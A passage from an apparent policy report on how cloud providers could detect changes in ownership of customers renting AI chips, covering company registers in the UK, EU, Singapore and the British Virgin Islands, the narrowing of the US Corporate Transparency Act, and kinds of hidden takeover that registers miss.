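A foreign parent may not appear in the register. British rules generally exclude foreign companies unless their shares trade on certain approved stock exchanges, and the register instead lists any individuals who control them. If a Shenzhen corporation with thousands of small shareholders bought Calder Lane Holdings, the entry might change from Ruth Calder's name to a statement that the company has no person with significant control, the British term for a beneficial owner. The guidance gives companies 14 days to report that they no longer have one. The provider should treat such a statement as a sign of a likely sale and ask who the new parent is.

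Finally, the software compares each new name with the sanctions and export-control lists and looks up the headquarters of any new parent. The provider should send the case to a reviewer the same day if the software finds a possible match, a parent headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or an incomplete ownership chain above a heavy user of AI chips. If Ruth Calder gives 30 percent of the holding company to her husband and his name matches nothing on the lists, the provider can update the file without a review.

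### Commercial databases

Few providers would want to connect to dozens of national registers themselves. Commercial databases such as Moody's Orbis and Dun & Bradstreet collect records from official registers, company accounts, stock exchange filings and local data suppliers. They link companies across countries, calculate chains of ownership and can alert a subscriber when a company on its list changes. Some also carry news of mergers, which can reveal a sale before the company has filed anything.

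Ownership data from commercial suppliers may add little independent evidence. Topograph, a company-data supplier, states in its documentation that all its data on British companies comes from Companies House. If two suppliers copy Companies House, their records will match even when the original filing is wrong. A cloud provider that pays for a second database to confirm the first should check that the two databases have different sources.

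EU law also limits what suppliers can sell to a cloud provider. Under *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024), part of an anti-money-laundering directive, suppliers that get access to register data for their compliance products may pass it only to authorities and "obliged entities", which are banks, accountants and other businesses that EU law requires to check their customers. Cloud providers are not obliged entities, so their subscriptions would have to draw on shareholder lists, published accounts or perhaps older data from when the registers were open. A provider should ask for the source and date of every link in an ownership chain, because a single chain may combine last week's filing with two-year-old accounts.

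### Registers outside the United States

FinCEN does not give cloud providers access to the US federal ownership register, so they cannot use it to check American customers. In other countries, access to registers varies far more than ownership thresholds do. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Register | Ownership threshold | Deadline for reporting a change | Who may search | Does a cloud provider qualify? |
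|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 25 percent of shares or votes, the right to appoint most directors, or significant influence or control | 14 days after the company confirms the change | Anyone | Yes |
| European Union | Generally 25 percent, or control | Varies by country; 28 days from July 10, 2027 | Authorities, obliged entities and people with a legitimate interest; anyone in Estonia | Perhaps, case by case |
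| Singapore | 25 percent of shares or votes | Seven days after the company hears from the owner, then two business days to file centrally | Singapore's public agencies | No |
| British Virgin Islands | 10 percent for filing; 25 percent for disclosure | 30 days | Authorities and people with a legitimate interest | Probably not |

#### United Kingdom

Britain has also begun checking the identities of people in its register. Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before appointment, and new owners of existing companies within 14 days of the company reporting them. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of live companies had complied a year later, and that the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. The feed includes the dates on which an owner's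 verification is due and complete. If a new owner misses the deadline, the provider has a reason to ask questions, but a verified identity does not prove that the person owns the company.

#### European Union

From 2018, EU law required member states to open their registers to the public. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement in a case from Luxembourg, because it considered public access too great an intrusion on owners' privacy. At least eight countries immediately suspended public access, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). A 2024 directive gave access to anyone with a "legitimate interest" in preventing money laundering, the crimes behind it, or terrorist financing.

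Member states had until July 10, 2026, to adopt the detailed access rules. On September 25, the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of them that had not declared full compliance. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria went from passing a law to running a working system in the two months that followed. Estonia was late too, but *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reported that anyone could still search its existing register by company or person in November.

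A cloud provider has a reasonable argument for access. The directive presumes that anyone likely to enter into a transaction with a company has a legitimate interest if they want to keep that transaction from being linked to money laundering or the crimes behind it. A provider about to sign a large contract fits that description. Those crimes now include breaking EU sanctions, but American chip rules are not part of EU criminal law. The European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024) lets a register refuse access if it reasonably suspects that the applicant will use the data for something unconnected with money laundering. A request for 1,000 more chips is probably a likely transaction, but routine monitoring of an existing customer is hard to describe as one. The provider might therefore get access when it signs or expands a large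 contract, but it should not count on access for continuous checks.

The register should answer an applicant within 12 working days. If it approves the request, it issues a certificate valid for three years and must answer further requests within seven working days. The provider would still have to show its connection with each company it asked about. It would receive the owners' names, months of birth, nationalities, countries of residence and interests in the company. Only journalists, civil society groups and certain foreign authorities are guaranteed information on past owners and a description of the ownership structure. A cloud provider might therefore learn that Lindqvist Imaging had a new owner without seeing the companies in between, including a parent that determined whether chip restrictions applied.

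Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes an attempt to get ownership data from 14 EU countries in 2025, before the detailed rules were due. Sweden granted instant access to a user with an accepted electronic identity. France and Austria took around 20 days, and Hungary took four months to respond and then refused. Germany had not answered a request from March when the organization published its results. Fees for a single extract were mostly small, such as €5 in Luxembourg. A foreign cloud company would probably have done no better, because an anti-corruption group is among the applicants these rules should favor.

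Shareholder lists are a possible substitute, but another ruling has limited public access to them. In a Latvian case decided on September 3, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law bars countries from giving the public unconditional online access to the personal data of all shareholders in public limited companies (*EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all*, 2026). The ruling concerns personal data, so countries can probably still publish the names of corporate shareholders, which are often more useful to a provider looking for a parent company in China.

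#### Singapore

A provider cannot buy data from Singapore's closed register of controllers, according to the *Ultimate Guide to ACRA’s Register of Registrable Controller 2026* by LeftRight Corp, a corporate-services firm. The deadlines in the table come from *Setting up & maintaining a Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)* by ACRA, the country's company regulator. They can add up to more than a month because a person who receives a company's notice asking about control has 30 days to reply, according to the accounting firm Kaizen CPA.

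A provider can still buy an ordinary company profile, which names the registered shareholders and officers. For a private company, a share transfer takes effect only when ACRA's electronic register of members records it, so a direct sale can appear in the profile quickly. In the Megaspeed case, a sale of Swiftdata's own shares would have appeared in Swiftdata's profile but not in Megaspeed's, and a sale of a foreign company above Swiftdata would have appeared in neither.

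#### British Virgin Islands

The British Virgin Islands opened its register to people with a legitimate interest on April 1, 2026. *Navigating the New Legitimate Interest Access Regime for BVI Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026), by the offshore law firm Appleby, lists the permitted purposes as combating money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing (the funding of weapons of mass destruction), and carrying out duties under the territory's anti-money-laundering laws. A cloud provider with evidence linking a customer to a weapons program might qualify, but one checking whether a customer has a Chinese parent company probably would not. Bermuda, another British territory, is more accommodating. The Government of Bermuda's *Legitimate Interest Access* includes people likely to do business with a company among those eligible for access, provided their purpose is to prevent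 financial crime and not to gain a commercial advantage.

Even a provider that qualified for access to the British Virgin Islands register would have trouble monitoring a customer. Each application costs $75, so weekly checks on one company would cost $3,900 a year. Companies file details of owners with 10 percent or more, according to *BVI Beneficial Ownership Public Access* (2026) by ArxSetup, a company-formation business, but Appleby reports that successful applicants learn only about owners with at least 25 percent. The registrar also tells the company's registered agent about the request and gives the agent five days to object, which could warn a hostile buyer that the provider is suspicious. EU registers, by contrast, must provide information without alerting the company.

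The British government wants its territories to open their ownership registers further. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *British Virgin Islands* (2026), a minister welcomed the new access on November 30 but warned that hostile states could exploit the territory's opaque companies. RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, a commentary from a British defense institute, gives a Chinese example. The state body that manages China's foreign exchange reserves acquired stakes in European energy and fiber-optic companies through seven British Virgin Islands shells, which controlled 28 holding companies in Luxembourg. The commentary does not allege that anyone broke the law. If a business at the bottom of such a structure rented AI chips, its cloud provider would need data from both Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands to trace the business's owner.

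### How much computing a new owner gets before the alert

The delay begins with the sale. The company then has to file the change, the register has to publish it, and the provider has to make its next check. Where access is restricted, the provider also has to wait for the register to respond. A reviewer then has to examine the result. The table gives the estimated delay for a customer that runs 2,048 chips continuously.

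| Stage | United Kingdom, live feed | European Union from July 2027, weekly requests | British Virgin Islands, monthly requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files the change | 14 days | 28 days | 30 days |
| Register publishes it | 1 day | 2 days | 2 days |
| Average wait for the provider's next check | 0 | 4 days | 15 days |
| Register answers | 0 | 9 days | 12 days |
| Reviewer raises the alert | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
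| Total | 17 days | 45 days | 61 days |
| Chip-hours used | 0.84 million | 2.2 million | 3.0 million |

The times for filing and answering are legal limits, with seven working days counted as nine calendar days. The other times are assumptions. The European Union's *Obligations of legal entities* (2024), part of the new anti-money-laundering regulation, sets the 28-day limit. An honest company may file much sooner. The British total could be longer, because the 14 days run from when the company confirms the change, not from the sale. The other two columns also assume that the register grants access, which is doubtful for a cloud provider.

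In the EU case, 2,048 chips × 24 hours × 45 days = 2,211,840 chip-hours, or about $4.4 million of computing at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of the same size. It reported in December 2024 that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to satisfy earlier export rules. The cloud customer's new owner would get 79 percent of that amount in 45 days and would pass DeepSeek's total on the 57th day.

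DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier research and experiments, and a model from 2024 is well behind the best models of late 2026. A buyer with the same number of chip-hours would also need the data and skill to reproduce V3. But a customer of this size could complete most of a substantial training run before a register search revealed its new owner.

In the EU case, daily requests and same-day reviews by the provider would save only about five of the 45 days, because the company has 28 days to file and the register has another nine to answer. A contract requiring notice within five days of a sale would save far more, if the customer complied. The delay matters much less for small accounts. A customer with 14 chips would use 15,120 chip-hours in 45 days, about half a percent of DeepSeek's total, so the provider could check such customers every few months and reserve frequent searches for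 the largest ones.

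## What the narrowing of the Corporate Transparency Act removed

The United States has had a federal ownership register since January 2024, but companies formed there no longer have to report to it. Cloud providers could never search the register, so they lost little directly when the government narrowed it. The larger loss was a legal duty that would have put many sales of American companies on record with the government within 30 days.

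### The register as first planned

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on January 1, 2021, overriding President Trump's veto, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). American companies form under state law, and most states do not ask who the beneficial owners are. The Act was meant to give law enforcement one place to look up those owners.

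FinCEN's first rule under the Act took effect on January 1, 2024. It covered corporations, limited liability companies (LLCs) and similar entities formed in the United States, and foreign companies registered to do business in a US state. FinCEN counted 32,556,929 of them, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Illicit Finance* (2026).

Each company had to report its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it. The report gave each owner's name, date of birth, address and a number from an identity document such as a passport. Companies that existed before 2024 had until January 1, 2025, to file, and those formed during 2024 had 90 days. After filing, a company had 30 days to report any change in its owners. Willfully filing false information could bring up to two years in prison.

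The Act's reports did not include the size of each stake or the chain of companies between the customer and its owners, so they would not have answered some of the most important questions under the chip rules. For example, if a customer had a parent corporation in Shenzhen, the reports would not have named the parent or its headquarters. The duty to notify in BIS's 2024 proposal has the same gap.

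The Act also exempted 23 categories of entities, largely because they were already regulated or gave similar information to another authority, as GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) explains. One category is the large operating company, which has more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in annual US revenue and a US office. Many heavy users of AI chips would have qualified for this exemption. Renting 700 H100s all year costs about $12.3 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and few companies can pay that without staff and sales. But a startup funded by investors might have too little revenue to be exempt, and a struggling startup is the most plausible target for a buyer who wants its cloud account.

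### Who could search it

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require KYC checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. They warned that such customers could hide behind shell companies, and wrote that the Act's new reporting requirement "could help decrease this risk". They also used FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner.

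Egan and Heim's proposal does not depend heavily on FinCEN's register. They expected malicious actors to keep disguising their identities, and suggested that government investigators carry out spot checks, since few companies would seek so much computing power. But they list checking customers' information against government registries as a possible duty for providers. A provider could not have used FinCEN's register to check the owners of American companies, because the Act made it confidential.

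The details are in FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023), the rule on who may receive the data. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Publishes Final Rule on Access to Beneficial Ownership Information* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists six groups:

- federal agencies engaged in national security, intelligence or law enforcement
- state, local and tribal law enforcement agencies with court authorization
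- foreign law enforcement agencies, judges, prosecutors and other authorities that meet certain criteria
- financial institutions that must by law check their customers, if the customer consents
- the regulators that supervise those institutions
- Treasury officers and employees

Cloud providers do not belong to any of these groups. A customer's consent would not have given them access either, because only financial institutions could rely on consent.

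Banks would have had to look up one company at a time, submitting details that identified the customer and receiving a transcript of that company's information, with no option to run open-ended searches, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023). But a bank needed consent only before its first request and could rely on it for later ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN's Final Access Rule* (2024). It could therefore have looked up the same customer repeatedly and noticed a new owner, which is what a cloud provider would want to do when re-screening.

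No bank gained access to the register. FinCEN planned to open it in five phases by spring 2025, but GAO found that FinCEN had completed only the first, a pilot with six federal law enforcement agencies that did not include BIS. The agencies' searches fell sharply in October 2024 and stayed generally low through March 2026. By then the Postal Inspection Service and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had withdrawn, and the FBI's agreement had expired. FinCEN had added one new user, the Treasury office that handles national security reviews of foreign investment, but had no date for the later phases.

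### The exemption and the deletion

Lawsuits interrupted the reporting before most companies' deadline. On December 3, 2024, a federal judge in Texas blocked enforcement nationwide, and a second Texas judge issued another order in January. The last block ended on February 18, 2025. On March 2, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies. Later that month, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all companies formed in the United States and all US persons from reporting.

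The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on August 11, 2026. The rule, which took effect on August 14, keeps the interim rule's exemptions and adds some smaller ones. Only companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction now have to report, and they report only owners who are not US persons.

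About 20,000 companies, or 0.06 percent of the original number, still have to report, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026). GAO gives 124,000 in its main text but about 20,000 in a note, where it describes them as the companies that would comply in the first year. The larger figure may therefore be the number of companies the rule covers, and the smaller one the number FinCEN expected to file. Foreign companies had filed about 15,000 reports by March 2026. On any of these figures, the exemption removed the reporting requirement for more than 99 percent of the companies.

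The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A Delaware company wholly owned by a Chinese investor reports nothing, while an English company with a registered branch in New York has to report its British owner. Lindqvist Imaging could rent chips over the internet without registering in a US state, in which case it would not report under either version of the rule. The register was therefore always of little use for checking foreign cloud customers, and since the exemption it is also of little use for checking American customers that foreigners have bought.

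FinCEN is also deleting data that companies have already filed. Its database held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026. Bisanz and colleagues say FinCEN will do this once, removing information about domestic companies and about individuals who appear to be US persons because they gave a document such as a US passport. FinCEN will not delete information about US persons that it receives after February 10, 2027. It will post a notice when it finishes but will not confirm the deletion of any particular company's data, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026).

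If an American company's report includes a foreign owner's details, those will probably be deleted too. The Treasury's announcement refers to deleting information about US persons, but Morrison Foerster describes the aim as removing whatever the final rule would not have required if it had applied from the start. Under that rule, a Delaware company would not have had to report anything, including its foreign owner's name.

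### What the change cost providers

A provider could have used the register indirectly by asking a customer for a copy of its report. The confidentiality rules restricted those who received data from FinCEN, but did not stop a company from sharing its own report. A copy would have been better evidence than an ordinary attestation, because lying to FinCEN was a crime. A provider can still ask for an old copy, but it cannot expect one that reflects a recent sale.

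The other losses affect providers only indirectly. Federal investigators can no longer look up the current owner of an American company in one place, and have to go back to subpoenas, bank records and commercial databases. This matters to a provider mainly because investigators might have discovered a restricted buyer and warned the provider, or put the buyer on a public list. But the pilot agencies were making few searches even before the interim rule, so they mostly lost a tool that might have become useful.

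Banks lost one way to catch false answers, which was to compare what a customer told them with what it had told the government. The American Bankers Association had supported the register because it could make identifying customers easier, according to American Banker's *CTA rollback takes away key AML tool for banks*. A separate FinCEN rule still requires banks to identify companies' owners, so a cloud provider that treats a customer's bank account as some assurance still benefits from that check.

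The duty to report changes was probably the most valuable part for re-screening. An honest buyer's lawyers would have had to identify the new beneficial owners within 30 days, and the company could then have given its cloud provider the same information. A dishonest buyer would have had to break the law by staying silent or lying, which could have given prosecutors a case, much as a false attestation might.

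A hypothetical example shows how much of this worked in practice. Tern Hollow Labs, Inc. is a Delaware startup with 12 employees, little revenue and a cloud account that its provider verified in 2023. The company filed its first ownership report in February 2024. On June 3, 2024, its founders sold all their shares to Omar Haddad, an investor in Dubai. On November 16, 2026, Haddad sold the shares to a corporation in Shenzhen.

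| Who might learn of the sale | Sale to Omar Haddad, June 2024 | Sale to the Shenzhen corporation, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | His name by July 3, 2024 | Nothing from the company |
| Agencies in the pilot | His name, if they searched for the company | Only his outdated name, until FinCEN deletes it |
| BIS | Nothing, unless another agency was allowed to share it | Nothing from the register |
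| The company's bank | Whatever the company told it or its own review found | The same |
| State of Delaware | Any new directors, by March 1, 2025 | Any new directors, by March 1, 2027 |
| Cloud provider | Whatever the company told it or the account record suggested | The same |

The provider's position is the same after both sales. In 2024 the government would have had the new owner's name within a month, but FinCEN did not send alerts to anyone, so an agent would have needed some reason to search for Tern Hollow Labs. In 2026 the register does not name the new owners, and until FinCEN finishes the deletion, an agent who finds the old report might take Haddad for the current owner. The original rule would have required the company to name the individuals who now control it by December 16, 2026.

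Even the 2024 result depends on Tern Hollow Labs having filed early. It could have waited until January 1, 2025 to file its first report, and the Texas order came four weeks before that deadline. After the March 2025 exemption it would have had no duty to file, so FinCEN might never have learned of either sale. Waiting was common, as FinCEN had about 6.5 million reports by November 2024, according to the lawyer David Lopez-Kurtz in *Shall Be Maintained*, or roughly a fifth of the number of companies the rule covered.

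The IRS and the Treasury's foreign investment reviewers may still learn of a sale, but a cloud provider cannot search their records. The IRS requires a company to report a change in the person who controls it within 60 days, though there is no specific penalty for not reporting, and tax records are confidential. The foreign investment reviewers learn of a purchase if the parties notify them, which the law requires only for some deals.

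### The arguments over the exemption

The Treasury's case rests on the cost to ordinary businesses. Secretary Scott Bessent called the change "a victory for common sense and American small businesses" and said that it would not compromise national security. In 2022 FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report, but that all companies together would spend about $22.7 billion in the first year. Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* reports that small-business groups also objected to the steep penalties and worried about the security of the data. They wanted FinCEN to delete what it had already collected.

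The Act lets the Treasury exempt further classes of entities if collecting their information would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. The Treasury reads the Act as requiring it to balance the usefulness of the information against the burden on companies, and maintains that the final rule does so.

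Critics doubt that Congress meant an exemption to cover nearly everyone. Leddy quotes Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S., who argued that the rule obstructs investigations of drug cartels' finances. Leddy also quotes the FACT Coalition, an advocacy group, which called the rule a victory for US adversaries and tax evaders. GAO found that the exemption may perpetuate the risks of American shell companies, and recommended that the Treasury identify ways to address the missing information. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, has acknowledged that domestic shell companies can still play a part in financial crime, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Director Cites ‘Urgent Need to Modernize’ AML Amid New Threats*.

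The examples GAO highlights involve drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud, so they are only indirect evidence about access to AI chips. The Treasury is probably right that most of the 32.5 million reports would never have helped an investigation, since most small companies belong to the people who run them. But this is a weaker reason for exempting American companies with foreign owners. If FinCEN had exempted only companies whose owners were all US persons, it would have spared most small businesses and still required a report from Tern Hollow Labs. However, a company hiding a foreign owner could have claimed the exemption and filed nothing, and FinCEN would have had trouble telling it apart from millions of honest companies.

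### State laws

State records are a poor substitute. Most states require companies to file reports that may name officers, directors or an LLC's managers and members, but GAO points out that these people may not be the beneficial owners. Delaware requires corporations to list their directors each year, but not their shareholders, and its LLCs don't file an annual report. The District of Columbia asks companies to name owners of more than 10 percent, but only in a report filed every two years.

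New York came closest to a replacement. Its LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires LLCs to report their beneficial owners to the state. But its definitions come from the federal Act, so when FinCEN exempted American companies, New York's law lost most of its scope too. State legislators passed a bill to restore it, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The law now applies to LLCs formed abroad and registered in New York. Even in its original form, it would not have covered Tern Hollow Labs, which is a corporation. The state also keeps the data confidential, so a cloud provider could not search it.

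### Attempts to restore or end reporting

The Corporate Transparency Act remains in force. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to its constitutionality. The National Small Business Association asked the Supreme Court to strike the Act down so that a future administration could not revive domestic reporting, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general supported Supreme Court review, arguing that the power to regulate companies belongs to the states (Bloomberg Law, *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review*, 2026). The Court declined to hear the association's case and a similar one on the first day of its 2026 term (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*, 2026). A later administration could therefore bring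 back domestic reporting by issuing a new rule.

A lawsuit might restore the reporting requirement sooner. On October 27, 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states, including Delaware, and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to strike down the interim and final rules. The states argue that FinCEN exceeded its authority, gave no reasonable explanation and did not properly consult the two officials whose agreement it needed, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026).

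The states have also asked the court to halt the deletion while the case proceeds. The Act requires FinCEN to keep a company's ownership information for at least five years after the company ceases to exist, which gives the states a strong argument for a halt. But it was unclear whether the deletion had already begun when they sued, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). If FinCEN completes the deletion and the states then win, millions of companies may have to file again, and FinCEN may never recover the names of people who owned a company in 2024 and have since sold it.

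A bill that has advanced in Congress would make the exemption harder to reverse. Lopez-Kurtz reports that the House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 425 by 26 votes to 25 in April 2026. The bill would remove domestic companies from the Act, so no administration could restore their reporting by rule. It would also order FinCEN to delete US persons' information within 90 days.

None of the attempts to restore reporting would let cloud providers search the register, because the Act limits access to government authorities and financial institutions. Congress would have to add cloud providers to that list. A simpler option would be for BIS to seek access as a law enforcement agency, which the Act already allows, and to warn providers when a customer's new owner is a concern. But BIS could do this for American customers only if they had to report their owners again.

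## Which takeovers ownership triggers miss

An ownership register contains only what companies report about their owners, so some takeovers would stay hidden even if every register were public and up to date. The table covers six kinds of hidden takeover, plus the case of a customer that served a hidden party from the start and so is never taken over.

| Situation | What the register shows | What is true | Best available remedy |
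|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee owner | A named person owns the company | That person follows a hidden buyer's instructions | Interview the owner and ask for proof of who paid for the shares |
| Allied shareholders | Nobody reaches the threshold | Several small shareholders vote together | Get the full list of shareholders and a signed statement about voting agreements |
| Control without shares | The old owner still holds every share | A lender, option holder or contractor makes the main decisions | Ask about large loans, options and management contracts |
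| Sale in a country without a usable register | The same foreign parent | The foreign parent has a new owner | Get dated ownership documents for the parent and require notice of sales at every level |
| False or missing filing | An invented owner, or one who has already sold | Somebody else owns the company | Compare the entry with records that do not come from the register |
| Trust, fund or other exempt entity | A trustee, a fund manager or nobody | Someone behind the trust or fund can direct it | Get the documents that give the power to replace the trustee or manager |
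| Hidden party from the start | A real owner who never changes | The company has always acted for someone else | Watch who uses the account and for what |

### Nominee owners

Many nominees are lawful. A bank may hold shares for a client, and British law requires the company to report the client if the stake is large enough. But a nominee whose role nobody reports can hide a takeover. If Ruth Calder secretly sold her holding company but agreed to remain its owner on paper, the register would not change and no ownership trigger would fire. If the buyer put a nominee in her place, the provider would see a new name, but it would probably not match any name on a sanctions list.

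Identity verification does not solve this, because a nominee can be a real person with a genuine passport. Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live* quotes Graham Barrow, a financial fraud expert, as saying that people were accepting just £500 to become a "ghost director" and that more British proxies were fronting companies controlled from overseas. This is one expert's impression, and it concerns directors rather than owners, but it fits the cases that the FATF and the Egmont Group collected in 2018, most of which involved nominees.

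In an interview, a hired nominee who has supposedly just paid several million pounds for an animation studio may struggle to explain where the money came from and what the studio is working on. Ruth Calder would not, because she founded the company, so an interview is a poor test when the seller stays on as the nominee. The provider would then have to notice a change in how the company used its account.

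### Allied shareholders

The number of people a hidden group needs to control a company depends on the reporting threshold. Three people can hold a majority of the shares if each stays below 25 percent, but it takes six if each must stay below 10 percent. A lower threshold forces the group to involve more people, any of whom might talk, but it also makes honest companies report many more ordinary investors.

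British law treats people who have agreed to vote together as if each held the group's combined stake. Three allies with 20 percent each would all have to appear in the register as holding 60 percent. They can avoid this only by hiding the agreement, which may be just a conversation.

A provider with a full list of shareholders can look for those who bought on the same day, bought from the same seller or share an address. Investors in an ordinary funding round also buy on the same day, so such a pattern is a reason to ask about voting agreements but doesn't prove that one exists.

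### Control without shares

Outsiders can gain power over a company without changing its list of shareholders. A company that owes more than it can repay may have to do what its lender wants. An option can give someone the right to buy the shares later at a fixed price, and a management contract can put an outside firm in charge of daily decisions.

Definitions of beneficial ownership cover some of these takeovers in principle. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) includes people who influence key decisions without formal ownership, such as a relative who no longer runs a family company but still approves its major financial decisions. But control is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. Many banks, for example, can veto some decisions of the companies they lend to, though few run those companies.

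In Britain, companies normally record secured loans, including the lender's name, on the public register at Companies House. Unsecured loans, options and management contracts often leave no public record, so the provider has to ask the customer about them. It should also ask whether anyone outside the company can decide who administers the cloud account or what runs on it, because a lender with that power matters more than one that can only block a dividend.

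### Sales in countries without a usable register

The British register should usually name the individuals behind a foreign parent, so a sale of the parent should change the British entry. But many companies name the parent instead, and their entries would not change if the parent were sold. An analysis cited by Transparency International UK, from before identity verification began, found 65,000 firms apparently breaching the rules by declaring an offshore company as their controlling person. That is about 1.3 percent of the five million companies on the register.

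When the buyer is a large corporation, its filings may reveal the purchase, because many corporations publish lists of their subsidiaries. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) used such lists to link 1,328 active British companies to 304 parents around the world. A provider could search these lists for its customers' names. A private buyer may publish no such list, so the provider would have to ask the customer for a dated certificate of the parent's directors and shareholders. The agent that set up the parent often issues this certificate, so its accuracy depends on how well the agent knows its client.

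### Whether company-formation agents ask for identification

The best evidence on these agents comes from Global Shell Games, a field experiment that researchers ran twice, about ten years apart. They posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company and emailed agents around the world to ask which identity documents they would need to supply. International standards require agents to identify the real owner. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the agent required a certified copy of photo identification, partially compliant if an ordinary copy was enough, and non-compliant if the agent required no photo identification.

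*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. In the first, the researchers made 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 agents in more than 170 countries. About 60 percent of approaches brought no reply, and 8.7 percent brought a non-compliant offer, meaning a company without identification. Among the agents who replied, 22 percent asked for no identification. In the second round, in 2020 and 2021, the researchers made about 5,400 approaches, and 10 percent brought non-compliant offers. Full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent of approaches.

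On average, a customer would have had to contact about 11 agents to get an untraceable company in the first round and 10 in the second. These figures do not establish that agents became more careless, because the two rounds drew on different pools of agents and the researchers warn against putting much weight on small differences. But the results show no improvement in practice, even though many countries tightened their ownership rules between the rounds.

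*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analyzed part of the first round, covering 1,639 agents in 176 countries. Of the replies, 48 percent fell short of full compliance. The rate was 36 percent in tax havens but 51 percent in the wealthy countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A provider may therefore be wrong to trust a certificate from an agent in a rich country more than one from a tax haven. Emails that mentioned the international standards or the penalties for breaking them did not increase compliance across the whole sample.

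The experiment measured what agents said they would require, and the researchers stopped before buying a company. This probably did not distort the results much, because one of the researchers had earlier followed 45 agents through to the final step and found that none changed its requirements. Most of the agents could be found through internet searches, so less visible agents may be worse.

The experiment's main limitation for re-screening is that it concerned new companies. An agent who checked the first owner's passport may never hear about a later sale, so the results could understate how often agents' records are wrong. The experiment also did not measure how many existing companies have hidden owners, and it did not involve cloud customers.

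The same researchers then tested banks in *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024). They formed shell companies, some suggesting corruption or terrorist financing and others looking innocuous, and used them to ask internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks were about as likely to offer services to high-risk companies as to low-risk ones, and about as likely to properly identify their owners. A customer's bank account therefore gives a cloud provider only weak evidence that somebody has looked closely at who owns the customer.

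### False and missing filings

For years the British register accepted whatever owners a company declared. Findley, Gullo and colleagues mention one entry for a Mr. Jesus Christ, whose country of residence was "Heaven". A reader would notice that entry but would have no reason to suspect a plausible invented name.

Identity verification, which became compulsory in November 2025, makes invented names harder to use. Most of the companies that had not complied by November 11, 2026, were on a path to compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. The overall compliance rate of about 90 percent is probably better evidence about directors than owners, because it reflects the annual statements in which companies confirm that their directors have verified. At the end of June, only 42 percent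 of owners had confirmed their identity to the register, compared with 55 percent of directors, according to official figures in Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). A provider should therefore check the particular owner's status and not rely on the national rate.

The start of verification also provided indirect evidence that many entries had been out of date. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) shows 15,300 accepted changes to owners' entries in the week before the deadline, up 62 percent on a year earlier, and 18,200 in the next two weeks, up 96 percent. Companies House believes the new duty prompted people to review their details. Some may instead have rearranged their ownership to avoid verification, and the figures do not separate those changes from corrections.

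The same report describes five companies with no genuine business that filed false accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million. They named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge. In the year to March 2026, Companies House used its new powers on compliance problems involving about 158,000 companies. It has also removed 22,900 documents from the register.

These figures count completed checks, corrections or enforcement, and do not estimate how often the named owner is the true one. Estimating that would require independently investigating the owner of each company in a random sample. A verified owner can still be a nominee, and a correction may concern a misspelled name. The figures also cover British companies in general and do not separate out those that rent computing power.

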